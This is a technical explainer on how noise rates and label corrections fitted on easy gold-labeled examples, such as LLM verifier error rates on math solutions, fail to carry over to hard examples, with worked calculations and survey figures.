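# Applying noise estimates and label corrections fitted on easy gold examples to hard examples

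## Why gold labels are easy and what is fitted on them

Label noise is the difference between a dataset's labels and the true ones. Large datasets nearly always have some, because no one can pay an expert to check millions of examples. Most of the labels come from a cheaper source that is often wrong, such as a small model, a hurried annotator or an automated judge. This source is the weak labeler, and its labels are weak labels. A common remedy begins with someone carefully checking a small number of examples. A label checked enough to count as true is a gold label, and the examples with both a weak label and a gold label make up the gold subset. Practitioners compare the two labels on this subset to learn how the weak labeler errs, then use the result to correct or discount the weak labels on the rest of the data, the pool. However, the gold subset is seldom a random sample of the pool,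 and tends to contain the examples that were easy to check.

Suppose a team has 100,000 solutions to math problems that range from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad questions. A small language model, the weak verifier, marks each solution correct or incorrect. The team wants to train a larger model, the strong student, to judge solutions better than the verifier does. Most of the solutions have only the verifier's marks as labels, but 2,000 also have gold labels. The team collected gold labels where checking was easy, either because a script could compare a whole-number answer with an answer key or because a mathematician could follow the argument in a few minutes. Hardly any of the 2,000 are olympiad proofs.

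### Why the gold subset leans easy

Hard examples cost more to label. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) list what can make a question hard, and nearly everything on the list also makes it expensive to label. A question may be hard because only specialists can answer it, because people take longer to answer it or feel less certain of their answers, because equally skilled people disagree, or because the only reliable method is slow, such as a scientific experiment. Existing datasets reflect this. Among the science, math and computing questions that Hase and colleagues took from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, 1,143 were at high-school level and 603 at college level.

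Scripts are cheaper than specialists but can check only some kinds of answer. *rStar2-Agent* (2025), a report on a math-reasoning model, admits only problems with integer answers, because current checking programs have difficulty recognising that (a+b)(b+c)(c+a) and (a+c)(c+b)(b+a) are equivalent. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) excludes proofs and long or complex answers. Both datasets are meant for reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for right answers, rather than for estimating label noise, but a team that wanted cheap gold labels would choose the same kind of problem.

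Experts also agree less on hard cases. For *ProcessBench*, a benchmark for finding the first mistake in a math solution, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave each solution to three annotators with doctoral-level training. If the three disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined, and the solution was discarded if no three of the five gave the same answer. The annotators hesitated on competition problems, even though they only had to find mistakes and not solve the problems themselves. This slowed the work and hurt its quality, so Zheng and colleagues supplied reference solutions. Even with this help, the first three annotators agreed on only 80.1% of correct solutions from Omni-MATH (olympiad problems), compared with 95.9% from GSM8K (grade-school word problems). For solutions with an error, the figures were 47.8% and 66.7%. These percentages exclude the discarded solutions, about 30% of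 the total, so agreement across all solutions was lower still.

Dropping disputed cases is common practice. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) describes how researchers use disagreement between annotators as a proxy for difficulty and exclude items above some threshold. Model-based filters can also exclude hard items. The *AceReason-Nemotron* pipeline keeps a problem only if DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, reaches the reference answer by majority vote over up to eight attempts. This removes problems with faulty answer keys and problems that are too hard for DeepSeek-R1. The company Mistral graded all the problems in its training set a second time with a stronger model because, according to *Magistral* (2025), the first grader would probably have discarded many difficult problems as unsolvable.

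Gold subsets are not uniformly easy. Annotator agreement is only a rough guide to difficulty. *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (2019) reports correlations of 0.30 to 0.34 between the two for biomedical text. Hard cases can also be included by chance. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, treat a hard yes-or-no case as one on which every annotator flips a coin. With fair coins, three annotators all agree a quarter of the time (2 × ½³), and the "gold" label they agree on is wrong half the time. Some filters also remove easy examples. The *AceReason-Nemotron* pipeline, for instance, drops problems that DeepSeek-R1 can answer in a short response. A very difficult problem can also have an integer answer, which is easy to check. Strictly, an easy gold subset is one that was easy to check, which usually but not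 always means easy to solve.

The shortage of gold labels for hard examples also limits research on them. Measuring a labeler's errors on hard examples requires gold labels for those examples, so experiments can cover only the ones that people have managed to label. Hase and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own work, and give unsolved scientific questions as an example of what their results may not apply to.

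### What people fit on the gold subset

The simplest thing to fit is a noise rate, which can be counted from the label pairs in the gold subset. If 1,200 of the 2,000 checked solutions are correct and the verifier accepts 1,080 of them, its true positive rate (TPR), the share of correct solutions it accepts, is 0.90. If it rejects 640 of the 800 incorrect solutions, its true negative rate (TNR) is 0.80. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) counts a language-model judge's two rates this way on a small human-labeled set. The same counts give a transition matrix, a table with a row for each true label and a column for each weak label. The verifier's rows are (0.90, 0.10) for correct solutions and (0.20, 0.80) for incorrect ones. *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2018) estimates the matrix from probabilities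 instead of counts. It trains a classifier on the pool to predict the weak label, then averages the predicted probabilities over all the gold examples that share a true label. Both methods produce a few numbers that describe the labeler as a whole, which a user can plug into a corrected accuracy estimate or a corrected training loss.

A relabeling model replaces weak labels with better ones. It is trained on the gold subset to predict the gold label from each example, usually together with its weak label. It then outputs a new label, or a probability for each possible label, for every example in the pool. In the math case, it might learn that the verifier wrongly rejects solutions that skip routine algebra, and reverse those rejections. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels*, formally define the goal as turning a noisy dataset of pairs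 (x, weak label) into one with the same x and an estimated true label. Designs differ in how much of the old label they keep. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a network by Veit and colleagues that learns the difference between the weak label and the human-verified one, and a method by Li and colleagues that trains on gold labels alone and then blends its predictions with the weak labels. Nguyen and colleagues use no gold labels. They start from examples whose given label matches a network's prediction, and they describe this initial group as small and potentially biased.

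Example weights and trust scores change how much each label counts but leave the label itself unchanged. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, define a trust score as an estimated probability that a given weak label is correct. The input is a set of features of the example and its weak label, and the training target is 1 where the weak label matches the gold label and 0 where it does not. Uzunoğlu and colleagues take their features from the weak labeler's internal activations at the last token of its answer. Once every label in the pool has a score, a team can multiply each example's training loss by its score or keep only the labels with the highest scores. Purity is the share of kept labels that are correct, so a filter that keeps 10,000 labels, of which 9,500 are correct, has a purity of 0.95. An example weight need not be a probability, and some methods look for the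 weights that make the trained model do well on the gold subset. Uzunoğlu and colleagues explicitly go from easy to hard, fitting trust functions on MATH, a competition dataset with plentiful labels, in order to train students for AIME, a harder contest with few labels.

### Two assumptions about noise

Write x for an example, here a problem with its solution. The class-conditional assumption is that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true label:

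P(weak label | true label, x) = P(weak label | true label), for every x.

Under this assumption, the verifier has the same TPR and TNR on arithmetic as on olympiad proofs. In *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels*, Zhu, Song and Liu (2021) write the general case with a separate transition matrix T(x) for each example, and note that most of the literature uses a single T for all examples.

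With difficulty-dependent noise, P(weak label | true label, x) changes with how hard x is. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, formalize a version in which errors become more likely near the boundary between the two classes, which they consider a reasonable model of human annotation. The true labels can still be definite. In their simplest example, a line separates the classes exactly, and the labeler errs more on points close to the line. Similarly, a math solution is either right or wrong, but a proof with one subtle gap looks a lot like a correct proof. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, say that the errors of small language models also depend on the example and are much harder to deal with than uniform noise.

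Anyone who fits a correction on easy examples and applies it to hard ones assumes that the relation between weak and true labels is the same in both places. For a noise rate, this means

P(weak label | true label, easy x) = P(weak label | true label, hard x).

Lee and colleagues explicitly make an assumption of this form for the human-labeled set and the test set. They justify it by noting that they use the same judge and prompt for both, but they also observe that a judge can do better on easier tasks. A related assumption, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls judge invariance, lets a user measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them when the model under evaluation changes. Hendrycks and colleagues make the stronger assumption that their trusted examples come from the same distribution as the pool's, which is false when the gold subset is easier than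 the pool.

A trust score relies on a different quantity carrying over, P(true label | weak label), which can change even when the verifier's error rates stay the same. In the gold subset, the verifier accepts 1,080 correct solutions and 160 incorrect ones, so 87% of accepted solutions are correct. If only 200 of 1,000 olympiad solutions are correct, a verifier with the same TPR and TNR accepts 180 correct solutions and 160 incorrect ones, so only 53% of accepted solutions are correct. If the TNR also falls to 0.50 on olympiad problems, the verifier accepts 400 incorrect solutions, and the share drops to 31%. A relabeling model or trust function that reads x could in principle account for these changes, since its output can vary by example, but a gold subset without olympiad problems doesn't determine what it should output for them.

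### Measures of difficulty

Whether a gold subset counts as easy depends on how difficulty is measured. Some measures come from people. School grade is the level of education at which someone could typically answer a question, so it mostly reflects how much knowledge the question requires. An expert rating is a specialist's overall judgment of difficulty, often on a scale as short as one to three. Researchers also count the reasoning steps in a written solution, which indicates how many separate results a solver has to combine. Hase and colleagues use these three measures along with cognitive skill type, question length and answer length.

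Other measures come from models. The pass rate is the share of models, or of repeated attempts, that get a question right. It captures difficulty for those particular models, and it rises if stronger ones take the test. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, separates the two influences by estimating a difficulty β for each question and an ability θ for each test-taker at the same time. In its simplest form, the Rasch model,

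P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

Under the Rasch model, a language model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is two units lower has a 12% chance. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, fit the Rasch model to the public results of several thousand language models on each of six benchmarks and sort the questions into ten bins by difficulty. When every language model answers every question, the Rasch model ranks questions in the same order as the plain pass rate. It ranks them better than the pass rate when different language models answered different questions.

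Human and model-based measures often disagree about which questions are hard. None of them measures the effort needed to check an answer, which often determines whether an example gets a gold label.

### Performance gap recovered

The usual score for a student trained on weak labels is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which Burns and colleagues introduced. It compares accuracy on the same task for the weak labeler, the strong student trained on weak labels, and the strong student trained on gold labels, whose accuracy serves as a ceiling.

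PGR = (student on weak labels − weak labeler) / (student on gold labels − weak labeler)

If the verifier judges 70% of solutions correctly, the student reaches 85% when trained on the verifier's labels, and the same student would reach 90% with gold labels, then PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is only as accurate as the verifier, 1 means it does as well as it would with gold labels, and a negative value means it does worse than the verifier. Computing the 90% ceiling requires gold labels for the whole training set, so researchers use benchmarks that have them and withhold them from the weakly supervised student.

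Hase and colleagues and Uzunoğlu and colleagues use scores that look similar to PGR but measure improvement over the strong student before any training on the task, not over the weak labeler. If the student in the example could judge 80% of solutions correctly before training, this kind of score would be 5/10, or 0.5, for the same result that gives a PGR of 0.75. PGR becomes unstable when the labeler is nearly as good as the ceiling. With a verifier at 88% and a ceiling of 90%, a change of one percentage point in student accuracy changes PGR by 0.5.

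## How labeling errors change as questions get harder

Difficulty can break the class-conditional assumption in several ways. The labeler may make more mistakes. The mix of mistakes may also shift, for example from false acceptances (wrong answers marked correct) towards false rejections (correct answers marked wrong). Mistakes may become systematic, so that the labeler repeats them on every similar example and other labelers make them too. These changes call for different remedies. For example, two extra labelers can outvote a mistake that only one labeler makes, but not a mistake they all share.

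### False rejections rise with difficulty

The most detailed measurements come from *Variation in Verification*, by Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025). They used 15 language models (GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters) both to write solutions and to judge them. The 4,444 problems came from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, college-level knowledge and natural-language reasoning. Each model attempted every problem 64 times, and they measured a problem's difficulty by its average pass rate across the 15 models. Each model then judged up to eight solutions per problem from each of the 15 models, half of them correct where possible, without seeing the reference answer.

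Zhou and colleagues sorted the problems into four equal groups by difficulty. TPR fell steadily from the easiest group to the hardest in all three domains and across model families, while TNR showed no clear trend. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, give the false rejection rates from this experiment as 0.6% in the easiest group and 49.0% in the hardest. A TPR measured on the easiest group would therefore be 0.994, compared with 0.51 on the hardest. The trend held with two other verification prompts, a verifier with 235 billion parameters, and a different measure of difficulty (how much eight answers from one small model vary).

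Zhou and colleagues explain this by suggesting that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one of their examples, which the 15 models solved in only 7.5% of attempts, two bags each hold five balls in the same five colors. Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, then Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. Bob's bag holds six balls when he draws, and two of them have the color Alice moved, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3. A small model answered 1/3, but GPT-4o, acting as verifier, counted only one specific ball as correct, somehow got 1/5, and rejected the solution.

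GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's written verdicts on a sample of 5,000 correct solutions at each difficulty level to check for mistakes in GPT-4o's own solutions. On hard problems, it found such mistakes in 39.1% of the false rejections. Faulty solving is therefore a major cause, but the other 61% or so had some other cause or contained a mistake that GPT-4.1-mini missed.

A simple model shows why solving and comparing would hurt TPR so much more than TNR. Suppose a verifier does nothing else, and each problem has one correct answer. Let s be the share of problems it solves, and let m be the chance that, when its own answer is wrong, it matches the wrong answer it is judging. Then

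TPR = s

TNR = 1 − (1 − s)m

If s falls from 0.95 on easy problems to 0.40 on hard ones, TPR falls by the same amount. With m at 0.05, which is plausible when answers are open-ended and mistakes vary widely, TNR falls only from 0.998 to 0.97. Real verifiers have much lower TNRs than this, so they must also accept wrong answers for other reasons, but Zhou and colleagues observed the same asymmetry between TPR and TNR.

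The same reasoning explains why verifiers did worse than a coin flip on hard language-reasoning questions, as measured by balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and TNR. Some of these questions have only three options. A verifier that always picks a wrong option rejects every correct answer, so its TPR is 0. It also accepts wrong answers that match its own. If the two wrong options are equally popular, it accepts half of the wrong answers, which gives a TNR of 0.5 and a balanced accuracy of 0.25. With ten options, the same verifier would reject eight of every nine wrong answers and reach a balanced accuracy of 0.44. Zhou and colleagues found no below-chance accuracy on ten-option or open-ended questions.

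Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested the link between solving and judging in a different field. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 math and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a conversational benchmark. Six models answered all 200 questions. Human experts marked the answers, and five of the models then judged them too. The table gives each judge's agreement with the experts as Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level and 1 for perfect agreement.

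| Judge | No reference, judge could answer | No reference, judge could not | Expert reference, judge could answer | Expert reference, judge could not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, every judge was close to chance on the questions it had failed to answer. Providing an expert's reference answer restored most of the agreement. The margins of error are wide, up to ±0.14, but the pattern fits the solve-and-compare account, in which judges do badly on hard questions largely because they have to work out the answer themselves.

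### False acceptances depend on who wrote the answer

Whether a verifier catches a wrong answer depends more on the model that wrote it than on the problem. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, one verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of wrong math solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Both figures come from the same problems, on which every model had produced at least one wrong solution, so the gap is not due to the stronger model failing only on harder problems. Weak models often contradict themselves, make arithmetic errors or never state a final answer. When asked for the chance that two random picks from the first six primes have an even sum, Llama-3.1-8B correctly wrote that a 2 and an odd prime give an odd sum, but then counted that case as even and gave a probability of 1. Strong models are more likely to make one early mistake, such as missing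 a case, and reason coherently from it.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, found something similar for seven models on five benchmarks. The more accurate the model, the worse raters tended to be at telling its right answers from its wrong ones after reading its explanations, and most of the decline was on wrong answers. Training a model on human preferences could have the same effect. Raters accepted some of an 8-billion-parameter model's wrong answers to grade-school problems when they saw no explanation. They corrected 72% of these mistakes after reading explanations the model wrote before preference training, but only 60% after reading ones it wrote afterward. These raters were three language models, but 19 undergraduates also judged answers to competition problems. The undergraduates were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with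 them. This test used only 40 problems, so the difference may be chance, but the explanations clearly didn't help much.

Solutions to harder problems tend to be written by stronger models. A team that needs solutions to olympiad problems will usually generate them with its strongest model, since a weak one would produce almost no correct solutions. TNR would then be lower on the hard problems even if difficulty itself had no effect on it. A gold subset of arithmetic solutions written by a small model would not show this drop.

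Difficulty may also have a direct effect on TNR for newer verifiers. Zhou and colleagues repeated the analysis with two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in "thinking" mode, which reason at length before giving a verdict. TPR again fell with difficulty, but this time TNR fell too, in all three domains. The earlier lack of a trend in TNR therefore applies to models without extended reasoning and is not safe to assume for verifiers in general.

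Both kinds of error can be severe on the hardest questions. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports a test on 21 research-level proofs, 10 of which had a fatal flaw. Language models with standard judging prompts missed the flawed statements and rejected valid proofs for pedantic reasons. An agent that checked each step separately caught all 10 flaws and accepted 8 of the 11 valid proofs. It rejected one of the others because it took a definition literally, where the human expert relied on an unstated convention. Twenty-one proofs are too few to estimate error rates, but the contrast suggests that a model's accuracy on hard proofs can depend heavily on how it checks them.

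### How much a stronger verifier helps

A better verifier helps on problems of medium difficulty, but much less on hard ones. Zhou and colleagues found that on medium problems, balanced accuracy rose almost in a straight line with the verifier's own problem-solving ability (a correlation above 0.9). On hard problems, with average pass rates between 10% and 30%, it levelled off at around 0.65 in mathematics and hardly moved in the other two domains. In one band of hard math problems, Qwen3-32B could solve about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet they were almost equally accurate as verifiers, at around 0.7.

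This plateau may not be permanent. "Hard" here means hard for these 15 models, and even the best of them failed on a large share of these problems. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a verifier must be fairly good at solving problems before its verdicts become reliable. A model that solves nearly all of these problems would be outside the range they tested, and different problems would be hard for it.

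Results with newer models are mixed. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compares GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models on olympiad-level proofs written by language models. The smaller models came within about 10% of the larger ones in balanced accuracy, even though frontier models are much better at solving such problems. The smaller models more often gave different verdicts on the same proof, and combining several prompts closed much of the gap. Some of their errors must therefore have been random, since averaging can't remove an error that recurs every time. On the other hand, a better labeler can reduce the effect of difficulty on at least some tasks. In one of the studies that Gupta and Joshi review, general language models lost about 20 points of accuracy on hard items, while the best systems lost only 8.

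### Human experts and answer keys

All these measurements treat some set of labels as true, and those labels also become less reliable on hard questions. The financial professionals who marked answers for Krumdick and colleagues had reference solutions and could look things up, but all three annotators gave the same definite verdict on only 54% of the answers. The researchers left out the 14% on which the annotators reached no consensus or agreed only that they weren't sure, so the reported agreement between judges and experts doesn't cover the answers that the experts found hardest to settle. Zheng and colleagues' math annotators also agreed less on olympiad problems than on grade-school ones.

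Answer keys also contain errors. Krumdick and colleagues checked the reference answers that GPT-4 wrote for the 40 MT-Bench questions and found that 15 were either wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. Wrong references can mislead judges. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, average agreement with the experts fell from 0.46 with no reference to 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one.

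Gupta and Joshi collect similar figures from other audits. In HumanEval, a programming benchmark, 11% of the reference solutions are wrong, as are about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a dataset of math solutions in which each step is labeled. In a sample of questions about writing database queries, 62% had annotation errors. In another audit, 16.4% of a set of answers marked wrong were actually correct, because the key was incomplete or the checking program failed to recognise an equivalent answer. These figures show that keys can be quite noisy, but none of them compares easy and hard questions within one dataset, so they don't show that the noise grows with difficulty.

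However, we should expect more wrong keys among the questions that look hardest, because a model is marked wrong when it correctly answers a wrongly keyed question. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key, and a model gives the truly correct answer 98% of the time. It gets about 20 of the 980 properly keyed questions wrong, and it is also marked wrong on nearly all of the 20 wrongly keyed ones. About half of the roughly 40 questions it appears to fail therefore have a wrong key, compared with 2% of the whole set. Anyone who ranks questions by pass rate will put many of the wrongly keyed ones in the hardest group, and will then count a labeler's correct answers to them as errors. The distortion is minor when the hardest group is a quarter of all problems and models fail most of them, as in the work of Zhou and colleagues, but it is serious when models fail only a handful of questions.

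### Errors that labelers share

An error is less damaging if a second labeler would catch it. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. They labeled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and the gold label was the majority vote of 100 people. Kohli measured how strongly the judges' errors were correlated, with an average φ of 0.391, and converted this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

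n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the pairs. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one pair. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, so even a unanimous label from this panel would be a doubtful gold label. The majority vote was hardly more accurate than the best single judge (72.0% against 71.8%).

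Other work also finds that models make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges amount to 3.51 independent ones. Two copies of one model that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, while the average between different models was 0.24. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same company or with the same architecture are more likely to choose the same wrong answer. But one pair of models with no publicly known connection agreed on 99.87% of the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong option will attract many models. The measure proposed in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares two models' agreement with a baseline that accounts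 for how strongly each question's wrong options attract other models.

Labelers also share errors with the models whose answers they judge. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) paired solvers and verifiers from several model families and measured how similar their written solutions were. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions were more similar to their own. Models that solved more problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. In the solve-and-compare model, sharing more errors means a higher m. For a verifier that solves 40% of problems, raising m from 0.05 to 0.60 cuts TNR from 0.97 to 0.64.

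The evidence that people share more of their errors on harder items is weaker, and Kohli's results don't show it. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the 100 people disagreed, then simulated judges who had the same error rates at each level of difficulty but voted independently. The simulated judges' majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more often than the real panel's. Shared difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of this gap, or 13.5% when difficulty was divided more finely, into ten levels. Most of the panel's shared errors therefore come from something other than some items being harder for everyone.

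A more suggestive result comes from treating a model's most common answer over repeated attempts as correct. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, that answer was wrong on 25.85% of MATH-500 questions and on 73.33% of questions from the harder AIME 2024 contest. Repetition removes occasional slips, so the remaining errors are persistent, but the model may not have settled on one wrong answer. A wrong answer can win with only a few votes if the rest are scattered. This seems to happen often. In another study in their survey, only 37% of the winning answers were correct at the start of training, yet 92% of the correct-or-incorrect marks based on them were right, because most wrong answers didn't match the wrong winner.

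When the only labels are "correct" and "incorrect", though, persistent failure is enough to make verifiers agree on wrong labels, because two verifiers who are both wrong about a solution must give it the same label. Suppose two verifiers have the false rejection rates from the study by Zhou and colleagues and err independently within each difficulty group. If one wrongly rejects a solution in the easiest group, the chance that the other does too is 0.6%, so a second opinion catches almost every such mistake. In the hardest group the chance is 49%, so a second opinion misses about half. Any correlation of the kind Kohli measured would make this worse. Ensembles of weak verifiers, such as Weaver, have the same limitation. Shared errors also affect the student trained on the labels, which can learn a recurring error more easily than a random one.

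### Tasks that stay easy to check

Some problems that are hard to solve are easy to label. A completed Sudoku grid is correct if each of its 9 rows, 9 columns and 9 boxes contains every digit once and the grid keeps the starting digits. These checks are the same however hard the puzzle is. Lu and colleagues tested language models as verifiers on nine tasks and found that verifier accuracy was high, relative to how often models could solve the problems, on Sudoku, 3SAT (a logic puzzle that is slow to solve but quick to check), and the math benchmarks GSM8K and AIME. Verification helped less on matrix multiplication, where Lu and colleagues see no such shortcut, and on science and general-knowledge questions, where checking an answer takes about the same knowledge as producing it. Tasks that were easier to solve still tended to be easier to verify. The study shows that checking can be much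 easier than solving, but it didn't compare easy and hard puzzles of the same type, so it doesn't show that verifiers' errors stay constant as puzzles get harder.

When a program checks answers, its errors depend more on the form of the answer than on the difficulty of the problem. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers for math are right at least 99% of the time when they accept an answer, and they accept 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers. False rejections are usually caused by notation. Four configurations of common math checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of equivalent answers. Tests for computer code tend instead to accept wrong answers. An automated attacker found incorrect fixes that passed the tests on 28.5% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark. Proof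 checkers such as Lean can verify a proof however hard it was to find, but they can't check whether the formal statement matches the intended problem.

Quick checks can also supply some of the hard gold labels that a gold subset lacks. The team in the math example could easily add olympiad problems with whole-number answers and measure how often its verifier misjudges solutions to them. These checks would cover only final answers, so they would miss faulty arguments that reach the right number, and the verifier's error rate on olympiad proofs would remain unknown.

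## Applying one noise rate from easy examples to hard ones

A team with gold labels only for easy problems may use the verifier's error rates on those problems to correct every weak label in the pool. If the rates differ on hard problems, the correction can err in either direction, depending on whether TPR or TNR changes.

### How forward correction works

Suppose again that 1,200 of a team's 2,000 gold solutions are correct, but that the verifier now has a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.90 on the full set. This gives the following transition matrix.

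| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Incorrect solution | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Forward correction applies this matrix while the student trains. The student reads a solution and outputs s, its estimate of the probability that the solution is correct. The training program converts s into a prediction of what the verifier will do:

predicted chance of acceptance = 0.95s + 0.10(1 − s)

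The program then scores this prediction against the verifier's label with cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to that label. Suppose the student gives a solution a 99% chance of being correct, but the verifier rejected it. Without the correction, the loss is −ln 0.01, or 4.6. With it, the predicted chance of rejection is 5.9% and the loss is 2.8, so the student gets a smaller penalty when its prediction conflicts with a verifier that sometimes rejects correct solutions. After training, the team drops the matrix and uses s directly.

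Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) proved in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* that, given unlimited data and a flexible enough student, minimizing the corrected loss on weak labels produces the same student as minimizing the ordinary loss on true labels. The proof assumes that the noise is class-conditional and that the matrix is known and invertible. With two labels, the matrix is invertible unless TPR + TNR is exactly 1. In that case, the verifier would accept correct and incorrect solutions at the same rate, so its labels would carry no information.

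Their experiments show how much forward correction depends on having the right matrix. In one, they changed 60% of the labels in CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 categories, to a similar category. A network trained without correction reached 17.1% accuracy. Forward correction with the true matrix raised this to 68.4%, about the same as training on clean labels. With a matrix they estimated from the noisy labels alone, accuracy was 15.9%, slightly worse than with no correction.

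Gold Loss Correction, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, trains a first network to predict the weak labels and fills in the matrix with its average predictions on the gold examples. A second network then trains on the whole dataset, with forward correction for the weak labels and the ordinary loss for the gold ones. The first network trains on the entire pool, including hard examples, but the matrix averages its predictions over only the gold examples. If those are easy, the matrix will contain the error rates for easy examples, even if the first network is perfect.

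### What the student learns from the wrong matrix

Let q be the actual probability that the verifier accepts a solution, given everything the student can tell about it. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted chance of acceptance equals q, so training pushes s towards the value that solves

TPR × s + (1 − TNR)(1 − s) = q

which is

s = (q + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

TPR and TNR here are the matrix rates from easy solutions, while q reflects how the verifier really behaves. If the formula gives a number below 0 or above 1, the student outputs 0 or 1, respectively.

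Suppose 30% of a group of hard solutions that look alike to the student are correct, so the student should learn s = 0.30. In Case A, the verifier wrongly rejects more correct solutions than it did on easy problems, and its TPR falls to 0.65. In Case B, it also wrongly accepts more incorrect solutions, and its TNR falls to 0.60.

| | Easy rates still hold | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual TPR on hard solutions | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
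| Actual TNR on hard solutions | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Share the verifier accepts (q) | 0.355 | 0.265 | 0.475 |
| Student's estimate of the share correct | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Accepted solutions that are actually incorrect | 20% | 26% | 59% |
| The same share, as calculated from the easy rates | 20% | 30% | 12% |

For Case A, the acceptance rate is 0.30 × 0.65 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.265, and the estimate is (0.265 − 0.10) / 0.85 = 0.19. The student's estimate is too low in Case A and too high in Case B. The last two rows show a more serious problem, because a team that trusted the easy rates would think 12% of the verifier's acceptances were wrong when most of them are.

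The bias changes sign because the two kinds of error push in opposite directions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, by James Fiedler, gives a formula for the bias when a judge's rates come from the wrong population. If c is the true share of correct solutions, then

bias = [c × (change in TPR) − (1 − c) × (change in TNR)] / (easy TPR + easy TNR − 1)

In Case A, this is 0.30 × (−0.30) / 0.85 = −0.11. In Case B, the fall in TNR adds 0.70 × 0.30 / 0.85 = 0.25, for a total of +0.14. Most solutions to hard problems tend to be wrong, so a fall in TNR usually matters more than an equal fall in TPR.

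The two errors can also cancel. If TPR falls to 0.65 and TNR to about 0.77, the verifier accepts 35.5% of the hard solutions, the same as if the easy rates still held, and the student's estimate of 0.30 is right. But 45% of the accepted solutions are incorrect, compared with 20% under the easy rates. The team couldn't detect this from the overall frequencies of the weak labels. An acceptance rate of 0.475, as in Case B, could mean that none of the solutions are correct (if TNR is 0.525) or that 94% are (if TPR is 0.50 and TNR is 0.90). Distinguishing these cases requires gold labels for hard solutions or some further assumption about the noise.

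### When the final decision survives

Often a student only has to give a yes or no answer. With the easy rates above, s is greater than 0.5 when q is greater than 0.525, the midpoint between the easy acceptance rates for correct solutions (0.95) and incorrect ones (0.10). In both cases q stays below 0.525, so the student would still label the whole group incorrect, which is the best single answer when only 30% of the group is correct. With TPR at 0.65, TNR would have to fall below 0.53 to change that answer.

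A more capable student may distinguish correct hard solutions from incorrect ones. Then q is the hard TPR for a correct solution and 1 minus the hard TNR for an incorrect one. The student accepts correct solutions if the hard TPR is above 0.525 and rejects incorrect ones if the hard TNR is above 0.475. In Case B, it gives correct solutions a probability of 0.65 and incorrect ones 0.35, so it labels all of them correctly but with much less confidence than an ideal student, which would give 1 and 0.

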